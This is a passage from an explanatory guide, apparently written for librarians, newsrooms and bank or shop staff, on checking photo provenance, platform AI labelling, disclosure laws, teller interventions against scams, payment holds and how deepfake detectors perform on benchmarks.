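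| Screenshot on Tom's phone | None | Nothing about its origin |

Sam uploads the screenshot to a website that reads Content Credentials and finds none. He tries OpenAI's public checking tool, which finds no watermark, so the result is inconclusive. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, leads him to Nadia's post, whose caption mentions only a flood. He then rings the county road office. "The road office just told me the bridge is closed but hasn't collapsed," he tells Tom. "The picture looks like one Nadia posted this morning, but I can't prove that from your copy."

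The editor of the local paper can go further, because she has Nadia's number and can ask for the file from the memory card. The file's record is valid, so the editor knows that the camera signed the picture and that nobody has altered it. But the record has no location, so she still compares the railings and the church tower with older pictures of Mill Bridge. She also asks for the frames Nadia took just before and after, because a whole sequence is harder to stage than one picture.

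Sam answered Tom's question, whether the bridge had collapsed, without any provenance data. The road office was the right place to check, and even a perfect record of the picture's origin would not have settled it. The editor needed that record because she wanted to publish the picture.

The usual mistake at a library desk is to treat a missing record as evidence of whether a picture is genuine. Take an invented example in which people bring in 100 pictures, 20 of them AI-generated. Four of the 80 genuine pictures still have a camera's record, and five of the fakes still have an AI company's record or watermark. Of the 91 pictures with neither, 15 are fake. The chance that one of these is fake is about one in six, compared with one in five before the check. As long as most genuine pictures and most fakes arrive without records, a librarian can learn almost nothing from a missing one.

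### Cameras and phones

Sony, Nikon, Leica and Canon have built signing into some cameras. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* works with still pictures but not video. It also checks whether the camera was pointed at a three-dimensional scene or a flat screen, which helps catch photographs of AI-generated pictures. According to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, Sony first offered its service for sharing proof of capture to news organisations and has now opened it to individual photographers. They have to buy a licence, so few amateurs' pictures will have this proof.

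Phones matter more because far more people use them to take pictures. Google signs pictures from its Pixel phones under the C2PA standard. In September 2026 Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. Sam Gregory describes how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, which has argued for such features for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

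1. Each camera sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. Apple certifies the matching public key.
2. The user switches on a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom. Apple calls the result a "digital negative".
3. If the user later chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, process the data just enough to make it viewable and sign the picture.
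4. The user ends up with an ordinary photo to edit freely and a reference picture that shows what the sensor recorded. If someone has erased a person from the first, that person is still in the second.

Apple puts the same signature on every reference picture, so the signature doesn't reveal whose phone took the picture. This protects someone who films police violence, for example. Apple can also cancel every picture from a sensor that starts producing suspicious data. Gregory calls the system the most reliable yet for showing that a photo reflects reality, but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the system detects photographs of screens.

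Users have to switch the mode on, so ordinary iPhone pictures will still arrive at the library without a reference picture. A bigger practical problem for archives is that once a negative is developed, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user recovers it.

### What platforms do with the records

Records of a file's origin are useful to most people only if the platform keeps and shows them. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. According to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people look.

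Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports better results from a second audit of more than 200 images and videos.

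| Platform | Share of AI content labelled in the second audit |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. But the test was easy, because all the files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had promised to mark their output. Criminals can choose tools that add no marks, so the share of deceptive AI content that gets a label is probably much lower than in the table.

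### The failure of Nikon's certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in an update on 27 August 2025. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a flaw in the way the camera combined several pictures into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that he could include an unsigned picture and the camera would sign the result. He also wrote software that disguised other images as Nikon raw files, so the camera could put a genuine signature on a picture it had not taken.

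Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then revoked all the certificates it had issued since the launch, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

That didn't fully solve the problem, because a cancelled certificate is harmless only if each viewer checks for the cancellation. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites kept accepting Horshack's fakes. Viewers that do check will presumably also reject the genuine pictures that photographers signed in those first days.

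An editor who relied on the signature alone would have had no defence against either mistake, but one who had also spoken to the photographer and kept the neighbouring frames would still have good evidence. It also makes sense to check an important picture again later, and in more than one viewer, because a record that was valid in August may be invalid in September.

### What people make of the labels

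Even a correct record can mislead people. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information made people doubt deceptive pictures more, especially if it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest pictures. Participants often confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Nikon's customers could face the same disbelief through no fault of their own.

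Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a similar problem with text in experiments with almost 5,000 people in the same two countries. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without human help. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

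Labels can also affect how people see posts that don't have one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU about posts that paired a claim with an image. The labels changed people's judgement in three ways:

- They found false claims less credible when the AI-generated image had a label, which is what the labels are for.
- They also found true claims less credible when the AI-generated image had a label.
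- They found false claims with ordinary photographs more credible when other posts had labels.

The last effect is the most worrying for a library or newsletter, because much deception uses a real photograph with a false caption. It also suggests that partial labelling can mislead people. If a platform labels a third of its AI content, people may take the missing label on the rest as a sign that it is real.

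For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 sighted and 13 blind or partially sighted people about AI-generated media. Both groups often overlooked the AI labels that platforms place in menus, and relied on titles and comments instead. The labels were even harder to find for people who use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud.

A helper can prevent some of these misunderstandings by putting the result into ordinary words.

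| What the viewer shows | What the helper can say |
|---|---|
| A valid record from a camera | "A camera took this, and nobody has altered it since. That doesn't tell us whether the caption is right." |
| A valid record from an AI tool | "AI made this picture. The story with it could still be true, so let's check that separately." |
| An invalid record | "Something has changed since somebody signed this. It might be tampering or a technical fault." |
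| No record | "This doesn't tell us anything. Most real pictures don't have one either." |

Nobody has tested these wordings. A library could test them by showing people a few pictures with each explanation, then asking whether each picture was genuine and whether its caption was true. People who give the same answer to both questions every time have probably confused the two.

### Recordings and documents

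A phone call doesn't come with a file to check, so none of these methods would have helped Sharon Brightwell. They might help with a voice message or a recording of a public meeting. If a speaker denies saying something, the most useful evidence is usually a second recording from a different phone or the organiser's copy.

A letter or invoice sent as a signed PDF works much like a signed photograph, since the reader's software checks who signed it and whether anyone has changed it. But most small firms don't sign their invoices, so a missing signature is normal.

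AI companies have also begun to mark text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026, and that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. Text watermarks generally favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect. The pattern is weak in a short message, and rewriting the text can destroy it.

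A detected mark would not show that a letter is fraudulent either. An honest supplier may use a chatbot to write politely about late payment, so Priya, the roofing firm's bookkeeper, would still have to ring the supplier. The quickest way to check a public notice, such as a school closure, is to compare it with the version on the school's website.

### What the law requires

The EU and California now both require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The two laws differ in whom else they cover.

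| Who | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators | Mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect the mark | Put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, and offer a free checking tool |
| People and organisations publishing AI content | Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | No duty in this law |
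| Large platforms | No duty in this article | From 1 January 2027, detect provenance data, show it and not knowingly remove it |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | No duty in this article | From 1 January 2028, include a hidden disclosure by default in new models |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 for each violation, with each day counting separately |

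The EU duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the extension covered only marking, so publishers have had to label deepfakes since August. Nobody has to go back and label older material, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

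Intermediaries should check whether the EU's labelling rules apply to them. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duty to label deepfakes covers people and organisations that use AI in their professional activity. A trade association in the EU that makes a deepfake of its chairman for a training video therefore has to label it. A newsletter usually doesn't have to label text written with the help of AI, as long as a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

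The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Signing does not prove that an organisation marks its content well. Meta was on the steering committee of C2PA when Indicator's second audit found that Meta's AI website apparently added no Content Credentials.

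California's law also took effect on 2 August, but the state rewrote it eight weeks later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the changes, which apply from 30 September. The law originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that the public can use in California. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one that is very hard to remove, where this is technically feasible.

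The free checking tool is the most useful part of the law for a librarian, because anyone can upload a file or paste a link. But a company's tool only has to recognise content from that company's own AI. A librarian who wants to test one picture against ten generators might need ten tools and half an hour, and still couldn't tell whether the picture came from a generator that ignores the law. The law allows companies to share a tool, which would greatly reduce the number of separate checks.

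The rules for platforms could make a bigger difference. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies to social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. These services will have to tell users whether provenance data is available, name the AI system or camera used, and let people inspect the details. If they comply, the copy of Nadia's photograph on the platform could keep its provenance data, though the screenshot on Tom's phone would still have none. Only public officials can sue over violations, so the law's effect will depend heavily on how willing they are to do so.

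### Vouching for the people who sign

A camera maker's certificate doesn't identify the photographer. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, a companion standard to Content Credentials, lets a named person or organisation add a separate signed statement to a file. Someone has to confirm that the name is real, and a body that already knows its members is well placed to do this. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations, similarly keeps a list of certificates belonging to news publishers whose identity it has checked.

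A photographers' association that wanted to vouch for its members would have to do three things:

1. Ask existing members to vouch for each applicant's name.
2. Use an established certificate issuer, because viewers won't recognise one that the association invents.
3. Give each certificate an end date and cancel it when a member leaves or loses a key.

The third step is the most likely to fail, because nobody complains when a former member's certificate keeps working. For an association of 60 photographers, an up-to-date members' directory may be enough, at least until more platforms display the records.

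A photographer in a dangerous place may not want to be named. An editor who knows who took the picture can keep the name private and vouch for the picture under the newspaper's name. The editor should also check the picture's provenance record before publication, because it may contain the location or other details that identify the source.

### Keeping the originals

An original file is the best answer to someone who claims that a real picture is fake. Newsrooms and archives have long kept negatives and master tapes for this purpose. A library's local history collection or a small newspaper can do the same with digital files:

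1. It asks for the file from the camera or phone, sent through a file-transfer service or on a memory stick. Chat apps often compress pictures and remove the attached data.
2. It saves the file unchanged, makes a second copy in another place and does all editing on a third.
3. It calculates the file's hash with a free program and writes it in a register, with the date, the name of whoever supplied the file and how staff checked it.
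4. It publishes a smaller copy with a short note on where the picture came from, and shows the original to anyone with a good reason to see it.
5. Once a year it recalculates a sample of the hashes to find files that have changed or decayed.

If someone accuses the archive in 2028 of altering a picture, it can show that the file's hash still matches the one it recorded in 2026. The evidence is stronger if the archive also shared the hash with somebody else at the time, for instance by printing it in the newsletter, because staff could have rewritten their own register.

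Software can now do some of this. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) describes a new tool that preserves Content Credentials in the systems institutions use to manage their pictures. The article is a product announcement and contains no evidence of how well the tool works. A spreadsheet and two hard drives are enough for a small collection.

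The first step is to get the original file, and it is the step people get wrong most often. Someone who has filmed a flood will usually send the video by chat app, because that's quickest, and then delete it to free up space on the phone. By the time anyone disputes the video, the only copy left has no record of when or where it was filmed. An editor can usually prevent this by replying the same day with "Please keep the original, and can you send me the full file tonight?"

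## Stopping a payment at the bank counter or the shop till

A bank teller or shop cashier doesn't hear the caller's voice or see the faked picture, so even a perfect fake can't fool them. They can ask about an unusual payment without knowing whether the caller used AI. But the caller may have prepared the customer for the question, as when Sharon Brightwell's caller told her not to tell the bank why she was withdrawing money.

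### A $15,000 withdrawal for a boat

AARP describes how India Pitts, who manages a Fifth Third Bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, handled a customer in her sixties.

1. The staff noticed that something was wrong. The woman was visibly shaken and urgently wanted $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She turned down a cashier's cheque and a wire transfer, which most boat sellers would accept.
2. Pitts took her into a private office. Few people will give up a secret in front of a queue.
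3. Pitts asked about the boat, and the woman couldn't describe the purchase. This kind of opening question works well because an honest buyer can answer it easily and won't feel accused.
4. They talked for 20 minutes, which gave the woman time to think. It emerged that a "sheriff", a "captain" and a "judge" had told her she had missed jury duty. To avoid arrest, she had to feed the cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk in a shop.
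5. Pitts put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, so that the doubts no longer came from one banker. She also asked the woman to fetch her phone from the car. The scammer had been on hold for 40 minutes, and the woman began to wonder why a real officer would still be waiting.
6. The bank opened new accounts for her, because she couldn't remember what she had told the callers.

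Even then she was only almost sure it was a scam. She fully accepted it after officers at the police station told her there was no warrant.

Managers at a busy branch will be most tempted to cut the fourth step, since it takes 20 minutes while customers wait. Pitts was also lucky that the phone was in the car. If the woman had kept the call going with the phone in her pocket, the caller could have listened and told her what to say, so staff should first ask a worried customer to end any call.

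If a customer still insists, staff can suggest coming back tomorrow, call the police or refuse the transaction. A shop can generally decline to sell a gift card, but a bank is holding the customer's own money, and its right to refuse depends on the contract and local law.

### Customers with rehearsed answers

Criminals expect these conversations. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) write in *Exposed to Scams* that fraudsters have scripts for dealing with anyone who steps in, and coach people on how to answer a cashier's or teller's questions. According to UK Finance, criminals posing as police officers may also ask a customer to help with an undercover investigation into fraud at the branch. A customer who believes this will see the teller's concern as a sign of guilt.

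Simple questions are easy to rehearse for, so staff need a follow-up that asks for detail.

| Staff ask | A coached customer may answer | A follow-up that is harder to rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the money for?" | "Building work." | "Who's doing it, and how did you find them?" |
| "Do you know the person you're paying?" | "Yes, he's a friend." | "When did you last see him?" |
| "Is anyone putting pressure on you?" | "No." | "Has anyone told you what to say if we asked?" |

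Criminals can add these questions to their scripts too, and a customer who believes in an investment may answer them all fluently and truthfully. The questions work best when the customer is lying on the caller's instructions and feels uncomfortable about it.

A cashier selling gift cards has a queue, no private office and no record of what the customer usually buys. But the cashier needs only ten seconds to ask who the cards are for and mention that no government office accepts them as payment. If the answer is worrying, the cashier can fetch the manager.

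A customer who is refused may try the next shop. Deborah Del Mastro had already spent more than five hours driving between retailers, so one refusal might only have sent her to another. A manager can reduce this risk by ringing nearby shops to describe the scam, without naming the customer. Banks can do more, because staff can put a note on the customer's account for other branches to see. *Safeguarding Main Street* (Gunther, 2026) reports that laws in some American states now require shops that sell gift cards to display a warning and train their staff.

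### The BankSafe study

The best-known evidence on training tellers comes from BankSafe, AARP's free online course. The hour-long course uses videos and games in which staff follow a customer's story, spot the signs of exploitation and decide what to do. In 2018 AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology ran a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees in about 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions.

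AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports the totals and averages, and dividing each total by its average gives the size of that group.

| | Trained staff | Untrained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 1,040 | about 780 |
| Money kept in customers' accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money kept per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in knowledge score | 133% | 33% |

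Trained staff saved about 12 times as much per person as untrained staff. AARP also uses a figure of 16 times, which compares the two groups' total savings and so is partly due to the trained group being larger.

A single customer accounts for much of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one person avoided losing $500,000. The typical victim in the pilot had less than $20,000 in the account. Without the $500,000 case, the trained group's average falls to about $385, five and a half times the untrained average. That would still be a very good return on an hour's training, but a few large sums can change the result considerably.

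How the two groups were formed matters even more. AARP recruited the banks, but its 2019 summary and Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) don't explain who decided which employees took the course. If keen managers or employees volunteered first, they might have stopped more payments even without the training. Gunther, who runs BankSafe for AARP, told Congress in 2026 that the study was a randomised trial of nearly 200 institutions. The earlier accounts count 82 institutions and mention a control group but not randomisation.

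It is unclear from the same summaries who counted the savings or decided that a stopped payment would have been a theft. If employees reported their own successes, the trained ones would have known better what to report. Trained employees reported more than four times as many suspected cases, but a course that teaches people to report will raise that number whether or not it prevents more theft. The summaries don't include a count of honest customers whom staff questioned or delayed. Gunther was a co-author of the study, so AARP was partly evaluating its own product.

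She now estimates that BankSafe has kept more than $560 million from thieves. According to a footnote on AARP's website, such estimates combine self-reported account data with the average savings from the 2019 study. They are therefore subject to all the pilot's uncertainties.

AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* reports that a family member was the culprit in 70% of the cases that staff stopped, and that most of the training course dealt with culprits the victim knew. A teller trained to notice a nephew hovering at the counter may be less ready for AI-enabled deception, where the customer may come in alone, frightened by a stranger on the phone.

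A bank with 100 branches could run a clearer test by randomly choosing 50 to train their staff first. It should count both the payments staff stopped and the honest customers they delayed. It should also check the same accounts a month later, because after a teller stops a payment, the customer can still send the money by phone.

### Why "half avoided a loss" is not a success rate

*Exposed to Scams* is the other study often cited for the value of stepping in. The researchers emailed more than 90,000 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, between 2015 and 2018, and analysed 1,408 replies. About 47% of respondents had ignored the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money.

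Among those who engaged, 20% said that an organisation had stepped in or tried to, and 51% of that group avoided losing money. This doesn't mean that tellers and cashiers prevent losses for half of the people they speak to, as other answers in the survey show.

Taken literally, the survey's figures show that people who engaged were slightly more likely to keep their money when nobody stepped in. Of every 100 who engaged, about 57 lost nothing. Someone stepped in for 20 of the 100, and about 10 of those kept their money, compared with about 47 of the other 80, or 58%.

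The likely explanation is that the groups were in different situations. Most organisations see a scam only when the customer is about to pay. Many of the other 80 had become suspicious and dropped out long before then. A fair comparison would need people who reached the till and weren't questioned by the cashier, but the survey didn't identify them.

The true effect could therefore be much larger than the raw figures suggest, or quite small. DeLiema and colleagues warn that their respondents may not represent everyone who meets a scam. Fewer than 2% of the people they invited took part, and those who had a dramatic rescue or a painful loss may have been more eager to respond.

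### Calling the police in Britain

In Britain, a teller who suspects fraud can call the police while the customer is still in the branch. UK Finance set up the Banking Protocol for this with police forces and trading standards officers. Under the protocol, workers in banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices learn the warning signs, and police come to the branch when staff call.

In April 2025, two customers returned to a high street bank to withdraw £15,000 for roofers who had cold-called them and already taken £16,000 without a contract. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff rang the police, who arrested both roofers.

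Police received 12,034 such calls in 2025. UK Finance credits the scheme with keeping £58.8 million from criminals that year and with 136 arrests, or about £4,900 a call and one arrest for every 88 calls. Since it began, the scheme has averaged about £5,300 a call and one arrest for every 49 calls.

These averages include calls where nothing was wrong, and UK Finance doesn't say how many. The prevented sum presumably counts what customers were about to hand over, but some would have changed their minds and others may have paid later by another route. Still, a uniformed officer has an obvious advantage over a teller in persuading a customer when the scammer has claimed to be the police.

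### Bank staff and shop clerks in Tokyo

The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026), a provisional report on fraud in the first half of 2026, counts 898 cases in which somebody prevented a loss and breaks them down by that person's occupation.

| Who stopped the fraud | Cases | Money saved | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 353 | ¥1,140 million | ¥3.2 million (roughly $20,000) |
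| Convenience-store clerks | 343 | ¥33 million | ¥97,000 (roughly $600) |
| Friends, cash machine users and other people off duty | 104 | ¥82 million | ¥790,000 |
| Everyone else, including police and care workers | 98 | ¥31 million | ¥320,000 |
| Total | 898 | ¥1,287 million | ¥1.4 million |

Clerks stopped almost as many frauds as bank staff, but bank staff saved about 34 times as much money. The clerks' help still matters to the customers, for whom ¥97,000 may be a month's food. Friends and strangers at the cash machine saved more than twice as much as the clerks, which supports teaching the warning signs to people who don't work behind a counter.

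Over the same six months, the police recorded 3,138 frauds with losses of ¥34.5 billion. People who stepped in therefore stopped about 22% of the known cases but only 3.6% of the money. Compared with the first half of 2025, the number of prevented cases fell by 14%, while recorded cases rose by 16% and losses by 46%.

### Most of the money never crosses a counter

Tellers can't stop payments they don't see. UK Finance breaks down authorised payment fraud by the channel that the victim used:

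| Channel | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 | Share of 2025 losses | Average payment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile banking | £96.9m | £301.8m | 52% | £735 |
| Internet banking | £262.5m | £218.5m | 38% | £2,183 |
| Branch | £43.6m | £35.8m | 6% | £6,769 |
| Telephone banking | £17.8m | £20.3m | 4% | £5,571 |
| All channels | £420.7m | £576.4m | 100% | £1,110 |

If branch staff had caught every fraudulent transfer that got past them in 2025, total losses would have fallen by only 6%. Including all fraudulent telephone payments, which may also involve staff, raises the figure to about 10%.

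The pattern in Tokyo is similar. Internet banking carried 47.9% of the losses and cryptocurrency another 22.6%. Transfers at counters and cash machines made up 13%, and cash and gold that victims handed over in person made up another 13%. Some of that cash must have come from a bank, so tellers may have had a chance to stop somewhat more of the losses than the counter figure suggests.

Britain's £58.8 million of prevented losses includes cash withdrawals, but the £35.8 million of branch losses in the table covers only transfers, so the two figures don't show that tellers stop 62% of the fraud they see. Brightwell's $15,000 in a box would have counted as a prevented loss if a British teller had stopped it, but not as a branch loss if nobody had. The Tokyo comparison is less distorted because the losses there include cash, but it still compares what people were about to pay with what they did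 pay.

Branches also look less important partly because they have tellers. Criminals may steer customers towards their phones to avoid a conversation with a teller. If so, the branch figure measures the fraud that gets past tellers but not the fraud they deter.

### Holds, calls and trusted contacts

Banks and lawmakers are trying to give online customers something like the pause that Pitts gave hers. One method is a hold, which delays a suspicious payment while somebody investigates. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud. In the United States, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, lets them hold an older or vulnerable customer's money for up to 55 business days in all. Gunther reports that 43 states have hold laws for the securities industry but only 26 have them for banks.

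A hold on every payment would be intolerable, so banks have to choose. Suppose that a fraction p of the payments they flag are fraudulent, that the average fraudulent payment is L, that stepping in saves the money with probability s, and that each honest customer's delay costs c in staff time and annoyance. Holding a flagged payment is worthwhile if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (sL + c).

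Suppose s is one half and c is £50, both guesses. For an average fraudulent branch payment of £6,769, the check is worthwhile if at least one in 69 flagged payments is a fraud. For an average fraudulent mobile payment of £735, at least one in eight must be. Banks therefore need far more accurate flags before having a person check mobile payments. This calculation slightly understates the value of holding mobile payments, since one fraud often involves several. UK Finance counts an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam, and stopping the first may prevent the rest.

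Customers often resent holds. The American Bankers Association's foundation surveyed 158 banks in autumn 2024 for *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Of the 84 that did business in states with hold laws and said whether they had used one, 42 had. Eighteen of those 42 thought the law had helped to prevent exploitation, and 14 thought it was too early to say. Nineteen reported angry customers, and seven reported that a customer had closed an account. One respondent wrote, "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't," because customers also complain when a bank fails to stop a fraud.

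The best evidence on what happens to the customers comes from Minnesota, where a law allows three-week holds. DeLiema (2025) analysed state records on the law in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*. Officials opened 638 investigations in 2024 after referrals from banks and others, up from 286 in 2022. They placed holds in 19% of the investigations, which protected $8 million.

*Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination, Perspectives from Fraud Victims* (Gao, DeLiema and Bindra, 2026) reports on 12 interviews with people who had experienced a hold, or with their representatives. Most understood why the bank had acted, but some felt the bank had taken away their right to run their own affairs. Many were unsure what the hold was for or how long it would last, and some had trouble paying their bills. According to *Financial Protection vs Autonomy, Perspectives from Fraud Victims*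 (2025), an earlier summary of the interviews, credit card companies closed some victims' accounts. The researchers recommend leaving customers access to some of their money and explaining the hold properly. Freezing only the suspicious payment avoids most of these problems.

Longer holds can seriously harm customers. InvestmentNews' *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* describes a client in Dallas whose advisers reportedly questioned his mental state and asked for seven documents to prove his identity. He produced six, and the firm locked him out of his account. A customer who needed the money for rent could not wait 55 days for an answer, whatever the firm's reasons.

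Banks can also ring the customer before releasing an online payment. This is the closest substitute for the talk in the private office, but a scammer can coach people for a phone call as easily as for a conversation at the counter. A genuine call from the bank also sounds like an impersonation scam. Bank staff should ask the customer to hang up and ring the number on the back of their card, and hold the payment until they do. This gives the customer a second-channel check and avoids teaching them to trust callers who claim to be from the bank.

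The third method is the trusted contact, someone the customer names in advance and whom staff may ring if something looks wrong. The contact can't trade or withdraw money. IBTimes UK's *76-Year-Old Nearly Lost His $3 Million Retirement to a Scam* reports that software at TIAA, an American retirement company, flagged a customer's withdrawal and staff reached his daughter.

FINRA's rules made trusted contacts standard among American brokers, but Rininger (2023) found them rare at banks. They are probably spreading, since nearly half of the banks in the ABA Foundation's survey that had used a hold law said they had notified a trusted contact. In Britain the police can alert payment firms to customers who seem especially vulnerable to fraud. In 2025, 32 of the 45 forces took part and flagged 741 customers, very few compared with the 248,000 cases of authorised payment fraud that year.

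A trusted contact can be the person taking the customer's money. In the BankSafe pilot, most of the people staff caught taking money from older customers were relatives. A lunch club volunteer who encourages members to name a contact should suggest someone who doesn't already handle their money and who usually answers the phone.

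## What software can do alone, and how to divide the work

Tellers, volunteers and trusted contacts reach only a small share of the people whom criminals target, and they need time with each one. A spam filter checks every message before anyone reads it, at any hour, and protects people who never attend a community event. It also does not depend on people remembering a lesson, staying calm or admitting that they are worried.

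Human defenses look weak compared with software. Postal inspectors had to send six items to about 20 households to keep one from paying a scammer again, and a Danish bank's message to its customers had no measurable effect. British banks, relying heavily on software, stopped £1.68 billion of one kind of fraud in 2025. If software did as well against every kind, an association might do better buying its members a good filter than training volunteers.

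### The fraud banks stop and the fraud customers authorise

The £1.68 billion was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details or breaks into an account. UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way. Losses fell by 5%, although cases rose by 11%. In the same year, losses to authorised payment fraud rose by 19%. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) shows both trends continuing.

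| Losses in Britain | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £744.2m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| Authorised payment fraud | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| Authorised share of all losses | 39% | 45% | 48% |

The 70p figure excludes authorised fraud, so it doesn't show how much of that banks stop. But losses from authorised and unauthorised fraud are moving in opposite directions, and the reason is fairly clear. When a thief in another city uses a stolen card, the bank's software can compare the device, the place and the purchase with the customer's habits. When a frightened customer makes a transfer on her own phone with her own fingerprint, nothing looks wrong, because she really is the customer. If the bank asks what the payment is for, she may repeat the cover story the caller gave her.

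Most of the deception also happens where the bank cannot see it. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) reports that criminals have often been in contact with a victim for a long time on social media or by phone before any money moves. Investment scams may start with small, ordinary-looking payments, which make the larger ones that follow harder to detect.

Software gives banks some clues to fraud. British mobile networks now send them real-time signals, which can show, for example, that a customer is on the phone while making a transfer. Other software looks for changes in how someone uses a banking app. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch says in UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) that stopping authorised fraud will take more than technology. His view is notable because BioCatch sells such software, though he was calling for banks and other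 industries to share intelligence, not for more community intermediaries such as librarians.

Even unauthorised fraud depends partly on deceiving people. Many card payments now need a one-time passcode, so criminals phone the cardholder and talk them into reading it out.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Detection software could in principle spare people from judging suspicious videos themselves. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on five-second clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. It used 271 real clips and 2,420 from seven modern video generators. It scored each detector by the area under the ROC curve, the measure Higham recommends for human judges, scaled here so that 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing.

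The nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 on an older set of deepfakes, but between 44 and 70 on the new clips. The detector that did best on the older set fell from 94.3 to 49.8, which is no better than chance. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces, whereas modern generators create the whole scene.

Newer training videos helped, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on videos from one new generator at a time and tested it on different kinds of scene. Retraining on one generator's videos raised its average score from 76 to 82, and it scored at least 93 on three commercial generators it had not been trained on. Retraining on another generator's videos hardly changed the average, and retraining on a third's lowered it. Buyers should therefore ask when a detector was last updated and which generators it has been tested on.

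People did little better. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They identified only 25% of the fakes from one generator, about the same rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes. Three detectors scored between 80 and 84 on that generator. Software can evidently pick up traces that people can't see, so a detector's result is useful as one clue among several.

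The clips were silent, so the test did not cover voice clones, and it included only detectors from academic research. Commercial products might do better, but the evidence on them is not encouraging. The best-known test is *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that people had shared online. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), freely available detectors lost about half their score on it, enough to reduce even a near-perfect detector to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. That paper presents a rival detection system, which is a possible source of bias. But *VendorBench-100* (2026) also notes that accuracy on this collection was far below what sellers advertise, and *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that academic and government detectors did poorly on real political deepfakes.

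Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60, and compressing an image, as many chat apps do, could make them significantly less effective.

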